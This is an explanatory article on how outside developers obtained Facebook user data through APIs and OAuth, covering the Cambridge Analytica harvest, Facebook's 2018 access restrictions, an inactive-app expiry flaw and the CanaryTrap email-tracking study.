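# Platform data-access restrictions and enforced data governance since Cambridge Analytica

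## How outsiders get platform data, and two ways to limit it

Most online platforms, including social networks and email services, share some of their users' personal data with other companies. A printing company can fetch a customer's pictures from Facebook, a scheduling tool can read a Google calendar, and a shop can get a new customer's name and email address from either platform. In March 2018, newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users from a personality quiz that collected it through this kind of connection. Facebook and other platforms then cut back the data that outside developers could collect. How well such cuts protect users, and whether they can substitute for rules that a public authority checks and enforces, depends a good deal on how the data reaches outsiders.

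### One request, step by step

Outsiders usually get platform data through an application programming interface (API), a set of addresses on the platform's servers to which other software can send requests for data or actions. *The Technicity of Platform Governance* (van der Vlist, Helmond and colleagues, 2021) traces Facebook's main API through archived developer pages. In that API, a user is an object with properties, such as a name and a birthday, and connections to other objects, such as friends and posts. An app requests a property or connection by name, and the API returns it in a standard form.

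A company that prints albums of people's Facebook photos needs a permission to get those photos from Facebook. A permission is a named category of data or action that an app may use once the user, and sometimes the platform, has agreed. The one for photos is called user_photos, and Meta, Facebook's parent company, lists photo books and printing among its allowed uses. To get other people's data through any permission except those for the email address and basic public profile, a developer must first pass app review, the platform's own check of an app. Meta's *App Review* divides this check into six parts, which include verifying that a registered business is behind the app, comparing the intended use with the allowed ones, and looking at how the developer will handle and protect the data. Developers often fail because they request permissions their app does not need.

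The login button uses a common standard called OAuth 2.0. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) also explains it with a photo-printing example. When she clicks the button, the app sends her browser to the platform, where she signs in, so the album company never sees her password. The platform then shows her the permissions the app is requesting. On Facebook she can agree to all of them, some or none. If she agrees, the platform sends her browser back to the app with a short code. The app sends this code to the platform with proof of its own identity and receives an access token, a string of characters that gives access to a particular range of data for a particular period. The app attaches the token to each request for data. The platform's server checks the token and returns the photos, which the app saves on the album company's own server for layout and printing.

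Limited access that the user approves was an improvement on the older practice Hardt describes, in which users gave their passwords to third parties (anyone other than the user and the platform who receives the data). The third party had full access to the account and had to store the password. The user could shut out one app only by changing the password, which shut out all the others too. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2025), a draft successor to the standard, keeps the basic arrangement of limited, user-approved access.

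Facebook introduced its API before its permission screen. According to van der Vlist and colleagues, Facebook had no permissions for apps until 2008. Developers could read a user's profile, photos, events and friends unless the user found the privacy setting and opted out. From 2010, apps had to list the data they wanted, and from 2014 most requests also had to go through app review.

### What revoking access leaves behind

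After the album arrives, the woman removes the app, and Facebook stops honouring its token. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), the technical standard, calls for the token to become useless immediately, apart from a short delay while the revocation spreads between servers. Platforms whose tokens carry their own authorisation need an extra check, or very short token lifetimes, to get the same effect. A user who forgets about the app still gets some protection. According to Meta's *Facebook Login*, a token in an app built with Facebook's standard developer kit expires about 60 days after the person last uses the app, and a permission that goes unused for 90 days lapses until the user grants it again.

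None of this affects the photos on the album company's server. The token governs requests to Facebook, and the company can open a file it already has without making one. Data that a third party has taken from a platform and stored on its own machines is a downstream copy, and platforms are fairly open about not controlling these copies. Google tells users that after they cut off an app, they may need to contact the developer to get existing data deleted. Google adds on a companion page that it cannot protect data on another company's servers, and that the developer's own policy determines how long the data stays there.

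*CanaryTrap* (Farooqi, Musa and colleagues, 2020) tested what happens to email addresses after Facebook apps receive them. In December 2018 the researchers set out to install 1,024 apps, mostly login buttons on ordinary websites, and gave each a different email address. They removed each app after about fifteen minutes. Since only one app had received each address, they could trace any later message to that app's copy. Over more than a year, 332 of the addresses received 12,704 emails. Most came from the apps themselves, which doesn't suggest misuse, because logging in to a shop often means joining its mailing list. But the addresses given to 16 apps also received mail from other senders. In seven of these cases the researchers could find no disclosed link between the sender and the app, and in three the mail was spam or attempted extortion.

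They then tried to get the data deleted. In April 2019 they contacted 87 developers. Of these, 42 never answered and 29 confirmed that they had deleted the data or closed the account, but 13 of those 29 went on sending email. The other 16 developers who confirmed deletion may have done it, or may only have stopped sending email. Email addresses are about the easiest kind of data to test in this way, because a company that keeps an address tends to write to it. If a company kept photos, there would usually be no sign of it.

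The procedure has become easier since then. Facebook now has a button that sends a deletion request to the developer of an app the user has removed. Yet in Meta's *Data Deletion Request Callback*, a page of instructions from November 2025, the company tells developers that they must delete promptly but need not submit proof, and that doing nothing will not get their app deactivated. (Elsewhere on the page it warns that it may disable an app whose automatic system for receiving such requests falls short.)

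Meta has much stronger powers on paper. Its Platform Terms, the contract every developer accepts, let it order deletion, demand certificates of compliance, and inspect a developer's computers and records. Normally it may inspect at most once a year and must give ten business days' notice. So a platform can pursue a downstream copy, but only as a company enforcing a contract. It has to find out that the copy exists, decide that it is worth pursuing, and get the developer to cooperate.

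### Routes that need no token

Outsiders can also get data without an app by scraping, which is the automated collection of data from pages or features built for human users, without an API offered for the purpose. A program loads a profile page much as a browser would and saves the contents. It needs no permission, so the platform has none to revoke and must try to tell programs from people. Farooqi and colleagues encountered such defences while automating their experiment, because Facebook restricts opening accounts in bulk and limits how often a user can add new email addresses.

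A platform can also license data to another company for money. The buyer may receive a continuous feed or a large archive, on terms the two companies negotiate. The people who wrote the posts are not normally party to the deal, and the platform does not show them a consent screen for it.

First-party use is what the platform itself does with the data it holds. The platform chooses what to show people, sells advertising and may train AI models, all without handing the data to anyone. Closing an outside route does not necessarily limit first-party use, as the history compiled by van der Vlist and colleagues shows. In 2018 Facebook stopped giving apps several items from users' profiles, including education, work and relationship status, but advertisers could still use some of the same categories to choose who would see their ads. A fair defence is that an advertiser who picks an audience on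 Facebook does not receive a file of names, so the targeting creates no new downstream copy. The change therefore helped users who worried about copying, but not those who objected to their relationship status being used to select ads.

Data that leaves Facebook through an app can also be brought back to target ads. Advertisers can upload lists of email addresses to Facebook to reach the people on them, and Farooqi and colleagues found 47 advertisers who had uploaded addresses from the experiment. Nine of the 47 had no recognisable connection with any of the apps.

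### Restriction and enforcement

An access restriction is a platform's decision to remove or narrow a way for outsiders to get data, charge for it, or require approval to use it. Facebook removed one when it stopped returning the profile items just mentioned, and narrowed another by limiting the friends permission to friends who use the same app. Charging for API requests and requiring app review are also access restrictions.

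The main argument for restrictions is that they work before anyone has copied the data, since nobody can reliably recall a copy. They apply to careless and dishonest developers alike, and nobody has to prove misuse. They can also be fast, and many of Facebook's changes in 2018 and 2019 took effect immediately, outside the normal schedule for new versions. But because restrictions don't distinguish between developers, they also break honest apps, and the company that imposes them has its own interests. Van der Vlist and colleagues cite internal documents showing that Facebook used app review partly to judge whether developers were giving it enough data in return.

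Enforced data governance means binding rules on who may hold data, for what purpose and for how long, with an authority outside the company checking compliance and penalizing violations. It needs several parts to work, and European law has examples of most of them.

The first way to limit the use of platform data is by purpose. Under the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, companies must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not later use it in ways that conflict with those purposes. The University of Glasgow's *GDPR Principles* quotes two more rules from the same article. A company may not keep data for longer than the purpose requires, and it must be able to show that it complies. Companies keep records to meet the second rule, because an inspector may need to check their compliance years later. Audits then test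 whether the records match what is on the servers.

Deletion duties can extend to copies of data that a company has already shared. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)* lists grounds for demanding erasure, such as unlawful use of the data or its collection from a child by an online service. Under the GDPR's chapter on the *Rights of the data subject*, a company that erases someone's data must notify each recipient to whom it disclosed the data, and must name those recipients if the person asks. The company does not have to notify recipients if doing so is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, an exception that could matter a great deal for data that has been passed on many times. Recipients that have been slow to answer users may also be slow to answer a notice.

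Penalties give people a reason to take the other measures seriously. In 2019, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, fined Facebook $5 billion over developers' access to data about users' friends and Facebook's poor vetting of apps. Somebody independent also has to apply the rules.

That last part matters because Meta's Platform Terms contain nearly all the others. The terms forbid developers to sell the data or to use it for surveillance or for decisions about housing and jobs. They require developers to delete data they no longer legitimately need, and they provide for audits and suspension. But Meta decides at its "sole discretion" whether to approve an app and whether to act against one, and any outside auditors work at Meta's direction. A user who thinks the company has been too lenient cannot use these terms to make it act. The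 terms are therefore conditions on access rather than enforced governance, however strict they look. A public authority will not necessarily do better in a given case. Regulators also choose which cases to pursue, and an unenforced statute may protect people less than a contract that a company enforces.

The two approaches can be combined, because the law can itself require a restriction. The FTC's 2019 settlement, as Farooqi and colleagues note, obliged Facebook to suspend apps whose developers would not certify that they followed its policies. The law can also close a route to data inside the platform. Facebook used to let advertisers select people by the sex they were interested in. It withdrew the option in France and then across Europe, citing "local laws", and had withdrawn it everywhere by 2018.

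Any measure of either kind, or a mixture, can be put to the same five questions:

1. Does it stop future collection by this route? A platform may announce a closure and still leave exceptions for partners, or a long period of grace.
2. Does it stop collection by other routes? Someone who loses access to an API may turn to scraping, or buy a licence.
3. Does it reach copies already taken? This covers the developer's own server and also anyone to whom the developer passed the data.
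4. Does it bind the platform itself, or only outsiders?
5. Who checks, and what follows a breach? It matters whether the person checking can see the servers, how long a case takes, and whether the penalty is large enough for the company to notice.

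## Cambridge Analytica and the permission Facebook had already closed

Cambridge Analytica got its Facebook data through an app that used the API largely as Facebook had intended. The people who installed the app saw a permission screen and agreed. Almost none of the other people whose data it collected had seen that screen, because until 2015 Facebook let users give apps their friends' data as well as their own. Before the app began collecting data, Facebook had already announced that it would end this kind of sharing.

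### How one user's consent covered her friends

Facebook launched the first version of its main API, the Graph API, in April 2010. According to the US Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019) against Facebook, once a user agreed to an app's permission screen, Facebook also sent the developer the data it had requested about the user's friends, without asking those friends. Developers could request thirty kinds of information about each friend, including birthday, photos, work history, relationship details and religion.

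Facebook users could refuse in advance to share their data with their friends' apps, but the setting, called "Apps others use", was at the bottom of the page for managing their own apps, away from the main privacy settings. By default it shared everything except religious and political views and the sex a person was interested in, and very few people changed it. Limiting posts to "Friends" didn't keep them from apps, since an app could still get them through any friend who used it.

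The arrangement had honest uses. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, later gave the example of a calendar that shows friends' birthdays. But by August 2013 Facebook had decided to end it. The company wrote in an internal document that users "should not be able to act as a proxy" for access to friends who had shown no interest in an app. The next month Facebook audited a set of apps and found one that had made more than 450 million requests for data, about 33 times its number of monthly users.

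Facebook announced the closure on 30 April 2014, along with a second version of the API. New apps could not get friends' data, but existing apps kept their access until 30 April 2015. Facebook told developers about the extra year. According to the complaint, it did not tell users, who heard only that everyone would now choose for themselves what to share with apps.

### Kogan's quiz

Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology researcher at the University of Cambridge, created a Facebook app in November 2013 for academic work. In early 2014 he heard from SCL Elections, a British company that part-owned Cambridge Analytica and shared its staff and chief executive, Alexander Nix. Other Cambridge researchers had shown that the pages people "liked" on Facebook could be used to predict their personalities, and SCL wanted to use this to target political advertising. Kogan's app appealed to SCL partly because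 it already existed. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Cambridge Analytica, LLC* (2019), an existing app still had a year of access to friends' data, while a new one would have had none.

On 6 May 2014, six days after the announcement, Kogan asked Facebook for permissions that would last beyond May 2015. Facebook refused because the request would have broken its terms, according to the final letter on the affair from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2020). Facebook left the existing app running. On 4 June Kogan's new company, Global Science Research (GSR), signed a contract with SCL, and Kogan converted the academic app to the new purpose, keeping its extra year of permissions.

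Over the summer, the survey company Qualtrics recruited Americans in four waves and paid each a few dollars to answer questions and connect their Facebook accounts. Half initially refused to connect. The FTC found that Kogan and his clients then added a promise to the survey: "we will NOT download your name or any other identifiable information". But the app collected each person's Facebook user ID, a permanent identifier that leads to their profile, along with their gender, birthdate, city, page likes and list of friends. For the friends, it collected names, user IDs and the same basic details and likes. In *Questions for the Record* (2018), its written answers to the US Senate, Facebook said the app had asked fewer than 1,500 people for access to their messages.

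Kogan had survey answers only from the people who took the quiz. He used their answers and likes to train a model that could estimate personality from likes alone, then applied it to their friends' likes, generally requiring at least ten likes before he trusted a score. GSR matched the results to American voter records by name, date of birth and location, and sent the matched results to SCL. The first contract covered 11 states. A second, in January 2015, covered the other 39, and under it GSR also handed over much of the underlying Facebook data. GSR made the last transfer from its own copy of the data in May 2015, after Facebook had closed the friends permission.

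### From 300,000 installers to 87 million people

Facebook estimated that the app had collected data about as many as 87 million people worldwide. About 300,000 people had installed it, which gives an average of about 290 people per installer, including the installer. Only the installers, roughly 0.3% of those affected, had agreed to anything. Because some installers must have shared friends, the average friend list was probably longer than 290.

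Other counts give different averages. The British figures below come from the ICO and the Canadian ones from CIPPIC (2026), a Canadian legal clinic for internet policy.

| Where the installers lived | Installers | People exposed | People exposed per installer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide | about 300,000 | up to 87 million | 290 |
| United States | 250,000–270,000 | 50–65 million friends | 185–260 |
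| United Kingdom | 1,040 | at least 1 million in the UK | about 960 |
| Canada | 272 | more than 600,000 in Canada | about 2,200 |

The last two averages are far too high to reflect how many friends Canadians had on Facebook. The app could collect a Canadian's data through a friend in Ohio who took the quiz, so most of the exposure in Canada probably came from installers in other countries. A regulator that counted only the installations in its own country would have thought the problem was very small.

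Cambridge Analytica paid for data on American voters and received records on about 30 million of them, not on all 87 million people. That was roughly 100 records for each person who installed the app. The Guardian's first headline, in March 2018, gave a different figure of 50 million profiles.

### Would an earlier closure have stopped it?

Closing the permission sooner would almost certainly have kept Kogan from collecting the friends' data. The recruitment took place in the summer of 2014. If the closure had applied to every app on the day Facebook announced it, he would have got data on the people who took the quiz but not on their friends. If Facebook had closed the permission when it decided to, in August 2013, it would have done so before his app existed.

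Switching off Kogan's app would have been enough, without changing the timetable for everyone. In May 2014, four weeks before the contract with SCL, Facebook judged that Kogan's request broke its rules.

A month's notice would have prevented this harvest, and three months' would have stopped at least part of it. The argument for the extra year is that developers needed time to rewrite their software. In 2014 more than 13,000 apps were requesting friends' data every day, and a sudden stop would have broken many whose developers had done nothing wrong. But Facebook gave the extra time to every existing app without checking whether it still did what it had done before, which let a commercial project inherit the access of an academic one.

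Cambridge Analytica could still have profiled voters if Facebook had closed the permission earlier. The ICO found that most of the company's data was commercially available, including voter files and consumer records bought from data brokers. It also found signs that SCL wanted to add to Kogan's data by scraping, and discussions in 2015 about running a similar survey itself. Closing the permission in 2013 or 2014 also would not have recovered data that other developers had copied since 2010.

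### The companies that kept access

Facebook made exceptions to the April 2015 closure, and its descriptions of them changed. In June 2018 it told the Senate that it had given fewer than 100 companies extra time. It said most got less than six months, and one had until January 2016. Fewer than ten others could in theory have reached some friends' data through a test programme, though Facebook knew of none that had. A year later, the US Department of Justice alleged that more than two dozen developers, including gaming, retail, technology and dating companies, had kept access privately, some for years. It also alleged that a few developers from the test programme had access until June 2018. Facebook settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the department's *Plaintiff's Consent Motion for Entry of Stipulated Order* (2019).

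Most of the company names come from internal emails that Six4Three, the developer of an app for finding friends' swimsuit photos, obtained when it sued Facebook over the closure. In November 2018 the UK House of Commons DCMS Committee ordered Six4Three's founder, who was visiting London, to hand them over. The committee published 250 pages on 5 December. Its final report, *Disinformation and 'fake news'*, discusses them and names Netflix, Airbnb and Lyft as "whitelisted" companies, meaning they had access that Facebook did not generally offer. The report says that such companies kept "full access to friends' data".

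The emails it quotes support a narrower claim. Netflix was to get a user's whole list of friends, including those who did not use Netflix. Lyft got mutual friends, and Airbnb was offered a coded form of friends' identities for ranking search results. Facebook drew the same distinction in its *Response to Six4Three Documents* (2018), stating that some partners could see a list of friends, with names and profile pictures, but not the friends' private information. That seems a fair reading of the emails for these three companies.

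It does not answer the government's complaint, which alleges that other developers could still get friends' likes, religion, photos, relationship status and work history. The complaint does not name those developers, but in July 2019 Facebook disclosed that Microsoft and Sony still had access to friends' data. According to the Daily Herald, Facebook called this its own mistake and blamed old code that supported things like earlier PlayStation consoles.

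The committee reports that Facebook was managing 5,200 whitelisted apps, a widely quoted figure. But it comes from an email dated November 2013, well before Facebook closed the permission, so it cannot be the number of apps exempted from the closure.

### Privacy or money

Within hours of the emails' publication, Zuckerberg posted that Facebook had closed the permission to shut out "shady apps" that abused people's data. The emails show that he had also been thinking about revenue. In October 2012 he sketched a scheme in which developers would pay perhaps ten cents per user per year to read data, and could cover the bill by buying advertising. Later that month he wrote that without limits on access to friends, he saw no way "to get developers to pay us at all" beyond payments and advertising services. In November he proposed hiding from each app any friends who did not use it, and linked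 this to a friend-invitation feature that Facebook would charge for.

He was not very worried about leaks then. He wrote that he could not think of a case where data had passed from one developer to another and caused a real problem. This happened with Kogan's data two years later.

In September 2013 an employee proposed telling developers to spend $250,000 a year on mobile advertising to keep their access. In its defense, Facebook said that it had considered requiring advertising but rejected the idea, that it had always offered the platform free, and that it had never sold people's data. It also said Six4Three had picked the emails to help a lawsuit aimed at getting friends' data back. That objection deserves some weight, because Six4Three did have an interest in making the closure look cynical. But the government's complaint also describes a $250,000 threshold, under which Facebook would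 ask the bigger advertisers to confirm that they needed the data and cut off the smaller ones.

The emails show that Facebook weighed a developer's commercial value when deciding who would lose access. They do not prove that privacy was a pretext, since an internal document from August 2013, not written for the public, gives privacy as the reason for restricting access. Users had no way of knowing which companies were exempt, and Facebook, which profited from the exemptions, decided who received them.

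### Deletion by certificate

The Guardian first reported the transfer on 11 December 2015. According to the complaint against Facebook by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, or SEC (2019), a Facebook employee contacted Kogan and Cambridge Analytica that day, and within days both confirmed that Kogan had passed on personality scores. The employee told both to delete the scores and told Kogan to delete everything his app had collected. Cambridge Analytica soon reported that it had deleted the data.

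In June 2016 Kogan certified that he had also passed on names, birthdays, locations and likes, contradicting what he and Cambridge Analytica had said in December 2015. Nix signed Cambridge Analytica's certificate in April 2017, sixteen months after Facebook's request, declaring the data "permanently deleted". Facebook first acknowledged the affair publicly on 16 March 2018, as newspapers prepared to report it. The SEC alleged that Facebook had meanwhile described misuse of user data to investors as a hypothetical risk, and had told reporters in 2017 that it had found no evidence of wrongdoing.

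An audit in December 2015 would probably have found a good deal, and could have shown, six months before Kogan admitted it, that Cambridge Analytica held raw Facebook data. The ICO learned from emails and former employees that SCL staff had searched their servers for the data by keyword in early 2016. Yet in April 2017, around the time Nix signed the certificate, staff were still running scripts to remove a database called "kogan_import", along with backups and files in cloud storage. Anyone who inspected the servers between those dates would have had a fair chance of finding that database.

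Recovering all of the data would have been harder. The SEC alleged that Kogan had given data on about 30 million Americans to another company in the autumn of 2014. The ICO found data in personal Gmail accounts and on various servers, and evidence that it had reached staff at two universities. SCL had also merged the Facebook data into its larger voter database and used it to produce new scores, so deleting the original files would have left those scores in place. Facebook's contract was with Kogan as the developer, which may not have been enough to get an auditor into Cambridge Analytica.

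Public authorities had stronger powers but acted much later. The ICO examined 42 laptops and computers, 31 servers and 700 terabytes of material, some of it seized under warrant. Facebook paused its own planned forensic audit at the ICO's request. The ICO could not always tell whether data had come from Kogan's app, and it too eventually required the people it had contacted to certify deletion. In July 2019, the FTC alleged that others still held the data or models built from it. That December it ordered Cambridge Analytica to delete the data and anything developed from it, as MediaPost's *Cambridge Analytica Duped Facebook Users, FTC Finds* reported, but by then the company was bankrupt and had not responded to the case.

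The penalties in Britain were small. Facebook paid £500,000, SCL was fined £18,000 for ignoring an order from the regulator, and Nix was banned from serving as a company director for seven years. In March 2026, nearly twelve years after the data harvest, the Supreme Court of Canada heard the privacy commissioner's case against Facebook and reserved its decision.

### What the data was used for

The ICO found that Cambridge Analytica used mostly standard techniques and free, widely used software, although popular accounts often credited it with a powerful new method of political persuasion. Its models had some success with people whose data had trained them, but the ICO thought they were likely much less accurate for anyone else. Employees also worried that the company's public claims went beyond what it could do. The company advertised that it had 5,000 data points on each of 230 million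 American adults, which the ICO thought was probably an exaggeration.

The ICO concluded that Kogan's data could not have played a part in the 2016 Brexit referendum, because the data he shared was about American voters. Cambridge Analytica did a little work for the campaign group Leave.EU, using membership data from the UK Independence Party. The ICO understood that SCL had used profiles from the project to target advertising in the United States, and suspected that some of the data had been used in the 2016 presidential campaign. It could not establish which data was used in which campaign, and it did not try to measure whether the advertisements changed any votes.

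Byline Times (2020) objected that newspapers had treated the letter, a reply of limited scope to a committee's questions, as a full report clearing the Leave campaigns. It added that informed critics had never alleged the connection the letter was said to disprove. At a later hearing in the UK Parliament, an MP asked the Commissioner about newer evidence that might undermine her conclusions, from Brittany Kaiser, a former Cambridge Analytica executive. But much of the case against Cambridge Analytica's claims rests on the company's own code and internal messages, in which its staff had little reason to play down their work.

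## What Facebook's 2018 restrictions changed

Kogan could not have repeated his data collection in March 2018, because Facebook had closed the friends permission to most apps almost three years earlier. Facebook made this point on 21 March in a post called *Cracking Down on Platform Abuse*, but promised further limits. It had already planned some of these limits, and others were connected with new European data protection law. On 4 April, in *An Update on Our Plans to Restrict Data Access on Facebook*, its chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, announced nine changes, most of which dealt with routes to data that Kogan had not used.

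### What apps could read before and after

Archibong (2018) gave developers the technical details the same day in *API and Other Platform Product Changes*. Together, the two announcements describe the following changes.

| Route | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Events | With one user's permission, an app could read the events that person hosted or attended, including private ones, with the guest list and the posts on the event's wall | No guest lists or wall posts. Existing apps lost access on 4 April and had to pass a new review to get any of it back |
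| Groups | With an admin's permission, or in closed groups a member's, an app could read the group's content and its member list | Facebook and an admin must both approve the app. It gets no member list, and sees who wrote a post only if the writer agrees |
| Pages, the public profiles of businesses and organisations | Any app could read the posts and comments on any Page | New apps need Facebook's approval, and existing apps had 90 days to apply once reviews resumed |
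| Login: personal details | With the user's permission, an app could read religious and political views, relationship status, education, work history, and records of reading, listening, viewing and exercise | Nothing |
| Login: likes, photos, posts, videos and check-ins | The user's permission and app review | The same, with stricter requirements in the review |
| Instagram | Apps could use an older API that Facebook had recently decided to retire | Facebook retired it on 4 April |
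| Search | Anyone could find a person by typing in a phone number or email address | Facebook switched this off |
| Unused apps | An app could go on requesting data about someone who had stopped using it | Facebook blocks the app after 90 days without use, until the person agrees again |

Like the old friends permission, Events and Groups let one user give an app other people's data. A guest who connected a calendar app could give its developer the names of everyone else invited to a private party and whatever they had written on the event's wall. Facebook fixed this by leaving other people's details out of the data it returned. But apps with access to a group can still read all its posts and comments, as Facebook clarified in 2022. Someone who describes an illness in a support group may be easy to identify even without a name on the post.

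Apps could still get some data about users' friends after the 2015 closure. Until April 2018, Facebook offered one API for mutual friends, another for friends a user could tag, and a third that let web games invite people who had never played them. Archibong announced the end of all three.

Kogan's model used page likes, which remained available. A new personality quiz could still request them if the user agreed and Facebook approved. A year later, *API Updates and Important Changes* (O'Neil, 2019) announced new limits on apps "with minimal utility, such as personality quizzes" and more API removals. Existing apps had about three months to adapt to the removals.

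In 2018 Facebook had moved faster by keeping the closed profile fields in the API but returning them empty, as if the person had never filled them in. An app that requested someone's education got a blank and kept working. Deleting the fields outright would have broken apps already in use, according to van der Vlist and colleagues.

The search feature probably exposed more people than anything else on the list. Without needing an app or token, people with lists of phone numbers or email addresses entered them into Facebook's search and account recovery pages and saved the public profiles that came up. Schroepfer wrote that most people on Facebook could have had their profile scraped this way, which is many times the 87 million in the Cambridge Analytica affair. Each record was less revealing than one of Kogan's, since the profile was public, but it attached a name and a face to a phone number.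 Honest users also lost a useful way to find friends whose names were common or slow to type. In Bangladesh, searches by phone number or email address made up 7% of all searches.

Only one of the nine changes clearly reduced what Facebook itself collected. Some Android users had let the company record their call and text history so it could put frequent contacts at the top of a list. Facebook said it would delete logs more than a year old and stop uploading details such as the times of calls. The remaining two changes added a link showing people which apps they used and ended a product that let outside data companies offer ad targeting on Facebook.

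### Counting permissions

One way to judge the size of this cut is to look at the API's history, which Van der Vlist and colleagues tried to reconstruct. This was difficult because Facebook keeps no public archive of its developer site. They downloaded 3,394 current pages and retrieved 1,960,901 old ones from the Internet Archive, going back to August 2006. From these they worked out which permissions each version of the API had offered. They checked the changes against Facebook's blog posts, press reports and 7,000 pages of documents leaked from the Six4Three lawsuit.

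One study counted 8 special permissions on Facebook in 2008, 49 in 2010 and 72 in May 2012. In April 2018 the number fell from 47 to 36, a cut of nearly a quarter. The study calls this the first decrease, but its figures include an earlier and larger one, from 72 to 47. Much of the earlier drop probably came when Facebook closed the permissions for friends' data, since it had listed them separately from those for the user's own data.

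The number of permissions is a poor guide to how much data apps could get, especially in the early years. The eight permissions of 2008 covered only publishing on a user's behalf, because apps could read profiles by default. When Facebook ended that default in 2010, the number jumped even though the rules had become stricter. A permission for someone's religion also counts the same as one for the games they play. Comparing 47 with 36 is more useful because both figures come from the same system, but it leaves out the tighter conditions on the permissions that remained. For friends, likes and photos, developers now needed business verification and a contract with Facebook as well as app review.

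The archived pages record only what Facebook offered to developers in general, so they would not have revealed the private exemptions that some companies kept after 2015. They also do not show how often apps used a permission.

### The case for cutting access

The strongest argument for the 2018 restrictions is that cutting off access to data worked better than trying to recover it. The attempt to get Kogan's data back took more than a year and left copies behind. In April 2018, Facebook needed only one day to stop giving apps people's religious views, and it didn't have to find out which developers were dishonest.

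Limiting what unreviewed apps can collect matters because dishonest developers are hard to identify in advance. Kogan, for example, was a university researcher with an existing app. Under the 2018 rules, an app that had not passed review could get only a user's name, profile photo and email address, so a dishonest developer could take nothing more from Facebook through such an app. The limit also helps when a developer is honest but careless, because hackers who break into the developer's website cannot steal data that Facebook never sent there, such as a work history. For two of the apps they tested, Farooqi and colleagues found signs that hackers might have broken into the developer's website.

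Restrictions also require little public spending. More than 42,000 of the million most popular websites used Facebook apps, according to research cited by Farooqi and colleagues, and no regulator could inspect them all. A change to Facebook's server applies to every app that depends on it, including those run from countries where a European or American regulator has little power, and Facebook can make the change without waiting for public funding or a court hearing.

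The speed of the restrictions harmed honest developers and their users. Since 2014 Facebook had promised developers two years to adapt to a new version of the API, but ticketing and calendar apps lost access to Events data on the day they learned of the change. Archibong acknowledged that some businesses would suffer and offered them a form. Academic researchers, who used the same APIs, also lost access. Still, it is hard to think of a regulatory measure that would limit how much personal data strangers can collect as quickly.

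All of this assumes that a restriction does what the company has announced. In at least two cases it did not.

### The cut-off that kept sharing data

On 21 March 2018 Facebook promised to turn off access for any app that a person had not used in three months. One of the engineers who built the feature wrote to colleagues that they had made "2 years worth of changes" in about three weeks. Facebook then switched it on gradually, reaching all users on 24 May. These details come from the FTC's *Preliminary Finding of Facts in Support of the Order to Show Cause*, which relies largely on Facebook's written answers and its representative's testimony.

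The feature added a check to Facebook's server. Whenever an app presented a user's access token, the server looked up whether that user had used the app in the past 90 days. If not, it refused the request.

Suppose Ann and Ben are friends on Facebook and both join a fitness app. Ben stops using it after a week. Three months later, the app presents Ben's token and gets no data, as promised. But Ann still uses the app, which has a feature for inviting friends from one's hometown to a workout. To find them, the app presents Ann's token and requests Ben's hometown. Because Ann has been active, the server returns it without checking whether Ben has been active too.

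Facebook's representative later testified that this "was not something that the engineers would have known to test for". That is a little hard to accept, because Facebook was building the feature in response to a scandal about an app that had collected people's data through their friends. But the two cases differ in an important way, since Ben had once agreed to share his hometown with the app and had let Ann see it, while most of the people in Kogan's files had never agreed to anything.

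The flaw lasted for more than two years. An engineer on the login team noticed it on 16 June 2020. Facebook fixed it the next day, told the FTC on 29 June, and told the public on 1 July in a post by its vice-president of platform partnerships (Papamiltiadis, 2020, in *Improving Data Limits for Infrequently Used Apps*). Using records from the last several months, Facebook estimated that the flaw involved 5,000 developers. The FTC later reported that about 1,300 apps had received nonpublic data between June 2019 and July 2020. The two figures may use different definitions, and neither covers the whole period. The FTC's begins fourteen months after the feature launched.

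Apps received nonpublic data about 17.4 million inactive users. For most of them, the apps requested only facts that rarely change, such as a birthday or hometown, which an app may well have saved while the person was still using it. For 1.6 million people, about 9%, the apps requested data that changes. They obtained photos from 95,587 people, posts from the feeds of 81,865 and friend lists from 49,106. An app these people had abandoned could have collected their new photos and posts.

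*Upholding Our Commitment to Protecting Your Privacy* (2023) argues that no law or order had required the 90-day limit, that no app had received data against a user's privacy settings, and that Meta had found, fixed and disclosed the error itself. The second point is a good reason to regard the harm as modest. The first is weaker, because Facebook had told users in its settings that expired apps "can't receive additional non-public information". Someone who read that had less reason to remove the app by hand. Facebook's Privacy Checkup, a tool that walks people through their settings, made this worse by leaving expired apps off its list. In its 2023 order proposing stricter terms for the company, the FTC treated the difference between what Facebook promised and what it did as a misrepresentation.

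Nobody outside Facebook was well placed to notice the flaw, because the check ran on Facebook's servers and the data went straight from there to the developer's. Ben would have seen the app listed as expired, which was true of his own token. The developer would have seen Ben's hometown arrive but had no obvious reason to suspect a fault, since the app had requested that data and Facebook used its own signals to decide who counted as inactive. A researcher could in principle have caught the flaw by building an app, connecting two befriended accounts, leaving one idle for three months and then requesting its data through the other, but that would have taken someone who already suspected this particular path. Reading the public documentation would not have helped, because it described how Facebook meant the feature to work.

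The Groups restriction failed in a simpler way, because some apps kept access to group members' names and profile pictures after April 2018. *Changes to Groups API Access* (Papamiltiadis, 2019) disclosed this in November 2019. Facebook contacted roughly 100 partners that might have used the access, most of them makers of tools for managing social media accounts or streaming video. At least 11 had used it in the previous 60 days, nineteen months after Facebook announced that it was ending this access. Facebook saw no evidence of abuse, but said it would ask the partners to delete the data and audit them to confirm that they had.

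Facebook found both faults itself, which counts in its favour, but the public learned about them only because the company looked and chose to publish the result. Papamiltiadis linked the review of the Groups API to Facebook's new agreement with the FTC and predicted that the company would find more such cases. If the agreement did prompt the review, outside enforcement helped make the restrictions work by giving Facebook a reason to check them.

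### Planted email addresses

The CanaryTrap experiment tested the apps themselves after the main restrictions were in place. Farooqi and colleagues used email addresses as bait, partly because Facebook still let apps request them without review. From a list of 43,332 websites with Facebook features, they found 25,800 with a working app that asked for an email address and picked 1,024 at random.

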